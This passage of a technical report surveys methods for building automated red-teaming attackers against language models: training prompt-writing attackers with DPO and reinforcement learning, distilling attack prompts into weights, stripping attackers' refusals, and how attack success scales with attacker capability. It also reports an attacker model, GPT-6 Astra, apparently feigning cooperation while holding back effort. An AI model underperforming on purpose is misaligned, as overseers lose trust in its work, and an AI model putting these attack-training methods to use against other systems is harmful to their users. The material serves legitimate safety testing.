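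The later stages depend heavily on the earlier ones. In the GPT-2 replication by Srivastava and colleagues, reinforcement learning achieved little unless it started from an attacker fine-tuned on successful attacks that a prompted model had generated.

Fine-tuning on an attacker's own successes is already a crude form of reinforcement learning, as the gradient makes clear. When the score $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the gradient of the expected score is

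$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big] = \Pr(\text{success})\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\big|\,\text{success}\big].$$

Without penalties or comparisons within groups, failed attempts contribute nothing to the reinforcement learning gradient. The remaining gradient is that of supervised fine-tuning on the attacker's own successes, so a first small step of either method moves the weights in the same direction. The methods then diverge because reinforcement learning collects new attempts from the updated model. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a method in between, which fine-tunes a model on its own successes but collects new ones after every batch.

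### What training added in Jailbreak-Zero

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured a prompted attacker before and after training. The attacker was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the target was Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker received a description of each of 14 categories of harm and wrote 20,000 prompts per category. The target answered each prompt five times, and a prompt counted as a success only if the judge flagged all five answers. Under this strict rule, a prompt that works 80% of the time passes only 33% of the time.

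Besides the success rate, the evaluation measured coverage, diversity and fidelity. A category counts as covered if more than 10% of its prompts succeed. Diversity is the number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts. Fidelity compares the prompts with real users' messages, using a small language model trained on such messages. It equals 1 when that model predicts both equally well.

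For training, Hu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does some of the work of both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It takes pairs of a preferred prompt $x^+$ and a rejected one $x^-$ and minimises

$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x^+\mid c)}{p_0(x^+\mid c)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x^-\mid c)}{p_0(x^-\mid c)}\right).$$

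The DPO loss falls as the preferred prompt becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The model therefore learns from failed prompts as well as successful ones, but DPO uses stored prompts and does not generate new ones during training.

| Attacker | Categories covered | Success | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Prompted, adjusted for diversity and fidelity | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 216 | 0.480 |
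| Trained on random pairs | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on varied pairs | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on varied pairs and fidelity pairs | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on random pairs more than doubled the success rate but slightly reduced diversity and fidelity. To make the pairs more varied, the researchers started with 5,000 pairs per category and repeatedly deleted one of the two most similar successful prompts until 2,000 were left. This nearly doubled diversity and lowered the success rate by less than 4 points. To improve fidelity, they used pairs in which both prompts were successful and the more natural one was preferred. With both changes, the trained attacker was better than the prompted one on every measure.

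The attacker was trained only on the nine categories where prompting had already worked. Its success rate rose two- to fourfold on both these categories and five new ones, and it now covered four of the new ones. Training on more than 3,000 pairs per category made results on the new categories worse, which suggests overfitting.

These gains cannot be attributed to changing the weights alone. The prompted attacker used none of the judge's scores, while the training pairs came from up to 100,000 scored answers per category. The same judge scored both the training answers and the test results, so some of the gain may come from its errors.

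An attacker retrained in each round kept its advantage over the prompted attacker when the target was also trained. After the target had gone through two rounds of safety training on the prompts found so far, the prompted attacker's success rate had fallen from 21.1% to 13.7%, and the retrained attacker's from 48.4% to 39.4%. The diversity of the retrained attacker's prompts hardly changed.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

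Context distillation trains a model without a prompt to match its own outputs with the prompt. Let $D$ be the demonstrations or lessons in the attacker's prompt, and $c$ the short instruction for one task. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid D,c)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\big)\Big].$$

The starting model $p_0$ reads $D$ and writes outputs, and the new model learns to assign them high probability without seeing $D$. Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced this method, context distillation, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and explained how it differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. Fine-tuning on five demonstrations teaches a model to produce text like the demonstrations, while context distillation teaches it to write what it would have written after reading them.

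The method can preserve the prompted model's behaviour, including its variety. If the KL divergence between the two models reaches zero, they write every output with the same probability and so have the same success rate. Otherwise, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in their success rates to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a difference of at most 10 percentage points.

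But the distillation objective contains no score, so it doesn't train the new model to outperform the prompted one. If the prompted model never finds a certain strategy, the new model can't learn that strategy from its outputs. To try to outperform the prompted model, a developer can keep only the outputs that the judge marks as successes, which turns distillation into the filtered training described above.

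In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) tested how much of a prompt's benefit remains after distillation. On ten language tasks, an 11-billion-parameter model scored 9.0 without instructions and 43.4 with them, on a measure of overlap with reference answers. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without instructions, keeping about three quarters of the gain, and needed one-eleventh as many tokens per question. Snell and colleagues also distilled several prompts into one model, including more examples than would fit in a single prompt.

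A newer version trains on outputs that the new model writes itself. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the model answer without the prompt, while a frozen copy with the prompt supplies the probabilities it should have given each token. This reverses the divergence to

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\big\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid D,c)\big).$$

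Training with the reversed divergence may produce an attacker that uses fewer strategies. Suppose the prompted attacker uses two strategies equally often and the new attacker learns only one of them. The original divergence is then infinite, but the reversed one is only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

On maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 75.0% without a prompt and 79.0% when prompted with lessons from earlier problems. Without the lessons, it scored 79.5% after ordinary distillation and 80.9% after the newer version. Ye and colleagues suggest that the distilled models beat the prompted one because they had practised on extra problems. Some of the lead may also come from selection, since the researchers saved the model every two steps and chose the version with the highest test accuracy.

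Putting raw records of earlier attempts in the prompt lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5% on a separate set of problems, while lessons extracted from such records raised it to 77.4%. On a puzzle game, accuracy was 53.9% when the copy of the model with the prompt stayed frozen and 18.8% when that copy changed along with the model in training.

### Using better prompts to start reward training

*P²O* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) combines prompt search, distillation and reinforcement learning for problems that a model almost never solves, defined as those where at most one of six attempts succeeds. GEPA searches for instructions that help the model solve these problems. The model answers with the instructions in its prompt, but training raises the probability of the successful answers when the instructions are removed.

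GPT-Red's direct injections succeed 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6. At that rate, fewer than 1% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. The share would rise to 56% with a better instruction that raised the success rate to 5%.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, P²O reached an average of 63.0% on six maths benchmarks. GRPO reached 54.9% with about the same number of attempts, and 54.7% when it made 12 attempts per problem instead of eight. Better prompts therefore helped where extra attempts with the same prompt did not. Lu and colleagues left out tokens whose probability changed too much when the instruction was removed, because training eventually collapsed without this filter.

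### Changing the prompt and the weights at once

*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) introduces E-SPL, a method that improves a model's instructions alongside its weights and, unlike P²O, keeps the instructions after training. In each round, the model tries every problem five times under each of three instructions. Reinforcement learning updates the weights using these attempts. A frozen copy of the starting model compares successes with failures under the best instruction and writes a revised version.

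The weights change in every round, so the instructions' success rates cannot be compared across rounds. Zhang and colleagues therefore rank the three instructions within each round and combine the rankings into a running rating.

The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.1 on three sets of competition maths problems.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.6% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
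| Evolving the prompt only | 57.3% | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only (GRPO) | 56.3% | 50.0% | 38.8% |
| The same, with three times as many attempts | – | 50.5% | 39.2% |
| Evolving the prompt, then reinforcement learning | 58.1% | – | – |
| Both at once (E-SPL) | 60.6% | 52.7% | 45.1% |

The combination had its largest lead on the third test, which was the hardest because the model had trained on easier problems. The extra attempts explain little of this lead, since GRPO gained at most half a point when given as many attempts as E-SPL. Most results come from single runs, but three runs on BeyondAIME averaged 44.8% with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

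Used alone, prompting did better on some tasks and training did better on others. On questions that required a search engine, a different model scored 34.0% with prompt evolution, 44.2% with reinforcement learning and 48.6% with both, though the test had only 64 questions.

WHALE extends the search from instructions to the program around the model, which controls how the model uses tools and what enters its context. With small Qwen3.5 models, alternating between this search and weight updates beat either alone by 8 to 24 points across three tasks. It also beat a version that could change only the instructions and the weights, by 4 to 13 points. In maths, searching for a better program achieved almost nothing without a small weight update first. Kim and colleagues report each method's best test accuracy during its run, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

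Alternating frequently between training and program search worked better than finishing one before starting the other. WHALE, which alternates between them, scored 5 points higher on search questions and 9 points higher on maths than training followed by program search. A likely reason is that a prompt or program chosen for one version of the model may not suit the next.

No published work has tested E-SPL or WHALE on attackers. In red teaming, developers could read the attacker's strategies in its evolving instructions, while training improved how well it carried them out. But a model trained with E-SPL still performs best with its evolved instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest using context distillation to move some of these instructions into the weights, though they have not yet tried it.

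### How fine-tuning can weaken learning from prompts

Combining the methods assumes that a fine-tuned model can still learn from its prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) shows mathematically how fine-tuning can remove this ability. Like the work on hidden gradient descent, it applies a single layer of linear attention to regression problems. The pretrained model can infer a new rule from examples but can't answer usefully without them. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer questions about one rule without examples.

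The table gives the error beyond unavoidable noise as a share of the error from always predicting zero. The inputs have five dimensions, and the last two columns are for an unlimited number of examples. The opposite rule reverses the sign of every answer.

| What fine-tuning changes | Trained rule, no examples | Trained rule, many examples | Opposite rule, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
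| All attention weights | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Value matrix only | 22% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Value matrix only, with examples in some training prompts | 22% | 0% | 4.9% |

When fine-tuning changes all the weights, the optimal solution stores the rule in the value matrix and removes the comparison between the question and the examples. The layer then averages over everything in the prompt. This average is the right answer when there are no examples, but with nine examples the question makes up only a tenth of it and the rest is effectively noise. Adding examples therefore makes the model worse even on the rule it has learned.

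Training only the value matrix avoids this problem because it leaves the comparison intact. Adding examples to some training prompts removes the remaining error on the trained rule but makes the model slightly worse at learning the opposite rule.

These conditions are narrow, because real language models have many layers and softmax attention, and fine-tuning rarely reaches the exact optimum. Still, in a small test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuning on humanities questions with no examples in the prompt improved accuracy on prompts without examples and reduced it on prompts with seven. Training only the value matrix largely avoided this loss. Lee and colleagues call the test illustrative rather than conclusive.

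If the effect also applies to attackers, one fine-tuned to write prompts from an instruction alone may later make poor use of demonstrations or earlier attempts. GPT-Red's training probably reduced this risk, because the attacker had to read the target's responses and adapt to them within each task.

### Learning to copy or ignore examples

Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples is an obvious remedy, but its effect depends on the examples chosen. *Contrast Matters* traces the failures of random and similar examples to what each kind rewards during training. Random examples rarely help with the question, so a model trained with them learns to rely on its weights. Its ability to use a closely related example declined steadily during training, and it ended up worse at this than a model fine-tuned without examples.

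Examples that all resemble the question have the opposite effect. The model can often take most of the answer from its prompt, so it learns less of the task and doesn't need to tell relevant examples from irrelevant ones. To detect blind copying, the researchers put a paraphrase of the question among the examples and then shuffled all the answers. A model that matches questions would give the answer now paired with the paraphrase, while one that copies blindly might give any of the others. Models trained on similar examples copied answers from the other examples more often.

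The mixture that avoided both failures included some prompts with only random examples, some with only similar ones, and some with one similar example among random ones. The researchers occasionally added a paraphrase of the question with its correct answer. They tested at most five examples per prompt, on translation and on converting text into formal queries, so the best mixture for an attacker is unknown.

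Average accuracy can hide these problems, but a developer can check for them by running the attacker with relevant demonstrations, irrelevant ones and none. If its success rate is the same in all three cases, the attacker has probably stopped using the demonstrations. If it succeeds only with relevant demonstrations and its prompts closely resemble them, it is probably copying.

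## When the strongest model's weights cannot be trained

Outside testers, such as academic groups and companies that build on another firm's model, cannot repeat OpenAI's work on GPT-Red, which required the weights of a leading model and as much compute as some production training runs. They can instead prompt a strong closed model to act as the attacker, train a weaker open-weight model, or fine-tune a closed model through its provider's service.

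### What providers let customers fine-tune

In late November 2026, none of these services offered a provider's newest and most capable models.

| Provider | Newest models | Closed models that customers could fine-tune | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 series | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for existing customers | Supervised |
| Google | Gemini 4 series | Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Supervised |
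| Google | Gemini 4 series | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Supervised or reinforcement learning |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | None on Amazon's list | – |
| Amazon | Nova 2 series | Nova 2 Lite | Supervised or reinforcement learning |

OpenAI closed its fine-tuning platform to new customers on 7 May 2026, and active existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as the only model that customers could train on a reward. Its *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. Supervised fine-tuning covered only variants of GPT-4.1, according to a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and all models fine-tuned from them shut down on 14 January 2027, so an attacker model trained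 on this platform in December 2026 would be usable for only a few weeks.

Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list general availability of supervised fine-tuning for three Gemini 3 models in October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash in November, but none for Gemini 4. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains how customers can train two of the Gemini 3 models on their own reward. The customer supplies prompts and a function that scores the answers, and the service updates a small adapter added to the model. In principle, a tester could write a function that sends each answer to the target and returns the judge's score. Reinforcement learning can also start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so a tester could use both stages on a closed model.

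Customers can no longer fine-tune Anthropic's models, at least on Amazon's cloud. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Amazon's Bedrock platform was then the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model at the time, was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and customers could fine-tune it in only one region. It reached end of life on Bedrock on 10 September 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

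Amazon also blocks new fine-tuning jobs once a model has "legacy" status. All seven Llama models on the same list had reached that status or been retired by the end of September. Amazon still offers several ways to fine-tune other open-weight models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) covers Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announces support for models such as gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5 72B, with a choice of supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning.

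A team that downloads an open-weight model and trains it on its own hardware doesn't depend on these schedules. It can rerun the same attacker a year later, which makes it easier to tell whether a target has improved.

### Access rules and safety testing

Some providers offer approved users versions of their best models with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available, while Mythos is open only to members of trusted access programmes and has safeguards designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Google limits its "cyber" versions of Gemini 4 to defensive security work it has approved. Neither description mentions testing other models for safety failures, so a tester would need to ask whether such work qualifies.

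Testers also need to check the usage policies of every provider involved, including the target model's provider. Automated red teaming can produce thousands of requests that a monitoring system could flag as abuse. Google's release notes describe labels that attribute policy violations to individual end users, which help avoid enforcement against a customer's whole project. Running safety tests in a separate project, with written permission, would reduce the risk that they interrupt a company's other work.

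### How success depends on the attacker's ability

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of prompted attackers, gives some reason to choose the strongest available model. It tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. The 22 attackers were open-weight models, and the 29 targets included both open-weight models and closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker used up to four published prompting methods on 50 behaviours from HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts at each. The attacker's prompt accumulated earlier attempts, the target's answers and a judge's feedback, so the attacker could learn in context during the search.

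The researchers counted a behaviour as a success if any attempt worked, and kept the best method's result for each attacker-target pair. They measured an attacker's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate across the targets rose almost linearly with this score, with a rank correlation above 0.84.

More capable targets were harder to attack. The highest success rate against a target declined gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, then fell quickly once the target was more capable than that attacker.

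To model both effects, Panfilov and colleagues used the logit function, which turns a share $p$ into the logarithm of its odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Let $a$ and $t$ be the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, as shares between 0 and 1. The capability gap and the predicted success rate are

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(\text{success}) = k\delta + b .$$

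The second equation is a straight line in logits and an S-shaped curve in ordinary percentages. The researchers fitted a separate line for each target. The median line had $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, leaving out a few early Llama models that fitted poorly. For a target that scores 80%, it gives these predictions:

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap $\delta$ | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
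| 40% | −1.79 | 2% |
| 62% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 90% | +0.81 | 65% |

Doubling the attacker's odds of answering a test question correctly multiplies its odds of success by $2^{1.73}$, or about 3.3. The curve for one target is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, but where the steep part falls varies by target. Averaging over many targets smooths the curves, which is probably why the overall trend looks almost linear.

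For an outside tester, these results favour prompting a stronger model. Replacing an attacker that scores 62% with one that scores 80% more than triples predicted success in this example, without any training. But the last two rows of the table are extrapolations, because no attacker in the study scored much above 62%. The study used closed models only as targets, so the trend for closed attackers is inferred from open ones.

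The fit has some predictive value. The curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched results on closed reasoning models that were not used to fit it. But those models were all more capable than every attacker, so this tests only the lower end of the curve. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues suspect is due to the models' safety training. A target's general ability is therefore only a rough guide to how well it resists attacks.

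Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores on social-science subjects, such as psychology, than with their scores on science and engineering. The researchers suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion and an understanding of people, though the correlation doesn't prove this. If they are right, mathematics or coding results alone are a poor basis for choosing an attacker.

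A tester may also be able to save money on the judge that guides the search. In a separate experiment with two small attackers, better judges picked the most promising prompt more reliably, but success over all 25 attempts hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a cheap judge is enough during the search if a reliable one scores all the results afterwards. A more capable attacker might make better use of detailed feedback.

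### Comparing extra ability with extra training

Panfilov and colleagues did not test any reward-trained attackers, so their study cannot show whether prompting a strong model works better than training a weak one. They acknowledge that training could make a weak model a much better attacker than its general ability suggests. They also note that attackers trained against one target often transfer poorly to newer targets.

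Bullwinkel and colleagues' trained attacker appears to show such a jump, since it far outscored most models that had their refusals removed but were not trained as attackers.

The fitted curve gives a rough conversion from a training gain to an equivalent gain in ability. If training raises an attacker's success rate on some target from 20% to 60%, the logit of that rate rises by 1.79. Dividing by 1.73 gives an increase of 1.04 in the capability gap. A prompted attacker would need to improve from 60% to 81% on MMLU-Pro for the same effect. In this example, a tester who can train a model that scores 60% but can only prompt one that scores 90% would get a higher success rate from the prompted model.

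This calculation assumes that both attackers are tested on the same target with the same number of attempts, and that the stronger model tries equally hard. The assumption of equal effort is often wrong.

### When the attacker refuses

Safety-trained models often refuse to write adversarial prompts, even for a legitimate test. Panfilov and colleagues say that earlier studies therefore tended to use attackers with little safety training. They removed the refusals from all 22 of their own attackers before testing, so that the results would reflect ability rather than willingness. Testers who can only prompt a closed model cannot do this, so the model may perform much worse than the curve predicts.

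If an attacker accepts the task with probability $q$ and succeeds with probability $s$ when it accepts, the measured success rate is

$$q \times s .$$

A strong model that accepts 20% of requests and succeeds on 60% of those has an overall success rate of 12%. A weaker model that accepts every request and succeeds on 15% of them scores higher. The overall success rate alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether a low-scoring attacker was unskilled or unwilling.

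Repeated attempts help only if the refusals are partly random. If the strong model accepts or refuses each request independently, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. But if it always refuses the same 80% of tasks, it cannot succeed on more than 20% of all tasks, however many attempts it makes. Testers should therefore record how often the model refuses and whether it refuses the same tasks each time.

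Counting open refusals misses a model that appears to cooperate but makes little effort. Kovacs reports this behavior in GPT-6 Astra. Researchers can check for it by testing the attacker on a few tasks against a target that a much weaker attacker can defeat. Poor results would suggest that the attacker is unwilling, but it could do well on these tasks and still hold back on more serious ones.

If the closed model refuses to generate adversarial prompts, the tester can ask its provider for approved access or use a weaker model that will generate them. The weaker model's results cannot show what the stronger one would have found.

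### When training costs less than prompting

Ghosh and colleagues did not try to equalise compute between the two methods, but for a tester the choice may depend on total cost. The earlier break-even calculation for compute works for money too. Suppose that fine-tuning costs $F$ once, while prompting adds $k$ examples of $L$ tokens to every query at a price of $c$ per token. If the two attackers are otherwise the same, prompting is cheaper as long as the number of queries is below

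$$N = \frac{F}{kLc}.$$

Suppose training costs \$500 and the prompt contains 200 examples of 100 tokens each. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends a minimum of 100 to 500 examples, so 200 is within that range. At \$1 per million tokens, the examples cost 2 cents per query, and the methods break even at 25,000 queries. Many providers charge less for cached text, which is text that a prompt repeats from an earlier one. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the break-even point rises to 250,000 queries.

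Actual prices can be higher. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) prices the model at \$3 per million input tokens and \$15 per million output tokens from September 2026, though Anthropic's *Models overview* already lists a successor, Sonnet 5.5. The table uses the Sonnet 5 input price for comparison, but the \$500 training cost and the caching discount are still illustrative.

| Input price per million tokens | Repeated text at full price | Repeated text at a tenth |
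|---|---|---|
| \$1 (illustrative) | 25,000 queries | 250,000 queries |
| \$3 (Claude Sonnet 5) | 8,300 queries | 83,000 queries |

Caching may save less than this. From 12 January 2027, Google will charge 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and later models. If ten queries use the stored examples before they expire, and each later use costs a tenth of the normal price, the average cost per query is

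$$\frac{1.25 + 9 \times 0.1}{10} = 0.215$$

of the full price. At \$1 per million tokens, the break-even point is then about 116,000 queries instead of 250,000. Google's automatic caching also requires prompts to begin with the same text, at least 4,096 tokens long. A tester who selects different examples for each query, as Lu and colleagues did for translation, would largely lose the discount.

The formula also assumes the fine-tuned model costs the same to run. Google charges 1.5 times the base price for tuned models from Gemini 3 onwards. Let $B$ be the cost of everything in a query except the examples, at the base price. Fine-tuning saves $kLc - 0.5B$ per query. Suppose a query has 1,000 other input tokens at \$1 per million and 1,000 output tokens at \$5 per million, so $B$ is 0.6 cents. Without caching, fine-tuning pays for itself after about 29,000 queries. If caching cuts the cost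 of the examples to 0.2 cents, fine-tuning never pays for itself, because each tuned query costs 0.1 cents more than a prompted one.

The training cost can far exceed \$500, especially for reinforcement learning, which also needs answers from the target and scores from the judge. If each scored answer costs 0.2 cents, the 36,864 attempts in one of Tava's runs would cost about \$74, while the 1.6 million answers implied by Lee and colleagues' settings would cost about \$3,200. The basic formula also omits staff time, failed training runs and retraining when the target changes.

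Success rates usually matter more than any of these costs. Without caching, a prompted query costs 2.6 cents, while a query to a trained open-weight attacker might cost 0.6 cents. If the prompted attacker succeeds 10% of the time and the trained one 40%, each success costs 26 cents with prompting and 1.5 cents after training. At those rates, the tester would recover the \$500 after about 2,000 successful prompts.

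If the tester can instead prompt a much stronger model, the success rates might be reversed. Each success would then cost 6.5 cents with prompting and 6 cents after training. The tester would need 100,000 successes to recover the training cost, far more than most tests require.

### Interpreting a failed search

A confirmed success proves that the target can fail, whichever method found it. A failed search proves much less. If an attacker makes $n$ independent attempts without a success, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is

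$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If all 300 attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the attacker's success rate is about 1%. This limit applies only to that attacker, with the same instructions and mix of tasks, against the same version of the target. It also needs adjusting for refusals and judge errors. If the attacker refused 240 of the 300 requests, only 60 attempts tested the target, and the limit for attempts it didn't refuse is about 5%. If the judge detects only 80% of successful attacks, the limit for the full 300 attempts is 1.25%.

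When the attacker learns from each response, its attempts are not independent. The tester can then treat each complete search as one trial and start it with a fresh context and a randomly chosen task. Twenty searches of up to 15 queries each also use up to 300 queries, but if all twenty searches fail, the upper limit on the success rate per search is about 14%.

A trained attacker could do much better than these limits suggest. Suppose one strategy always works, but the frozen attacker uses it only once in 10,000 attempts. A search of 3,000 independent attempts has a 74% chance of missing it. The tester would then correctly conclude that this attacker probably succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. But an attacker that learned to use the strategy every time would always succeed. Tava's budget of 36,864 attempts would give a 97% chance of finding the strategy at least once, which would provide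 a successful attempt for reinforcement learning to learn from.

OpenAI's test with ten coding-agent tasks shows a similar limit in practice. A tester who had only frozen GPT-5.5 might have concluded that the target was safe on the harder tasks that GPT-Red solved.

Failure is even weaker evidence when the attacker is less capable than the target. On the median curve, an attacker that scores 40% has a 2% predicted success rate against a target that scores 80%, so it would usually fail even if a stronger attacker could succeed. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed models whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out. They also forecast that human testers will succeed less often as targets improve, so the testers' failures will become less informative too.

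Training an attacker does not guarantee an informative result either, as Yin, Jin and colleagues found when they trained small attackers directly against GPT-5.6. After any failed search, a tester can report that a particular attacker found no failures within a stated budget, along with the attacker's refusal rate and the judge's error rate. To claim that the target would also resist a trained attacker, the tester has to train one or get results from someone who has.
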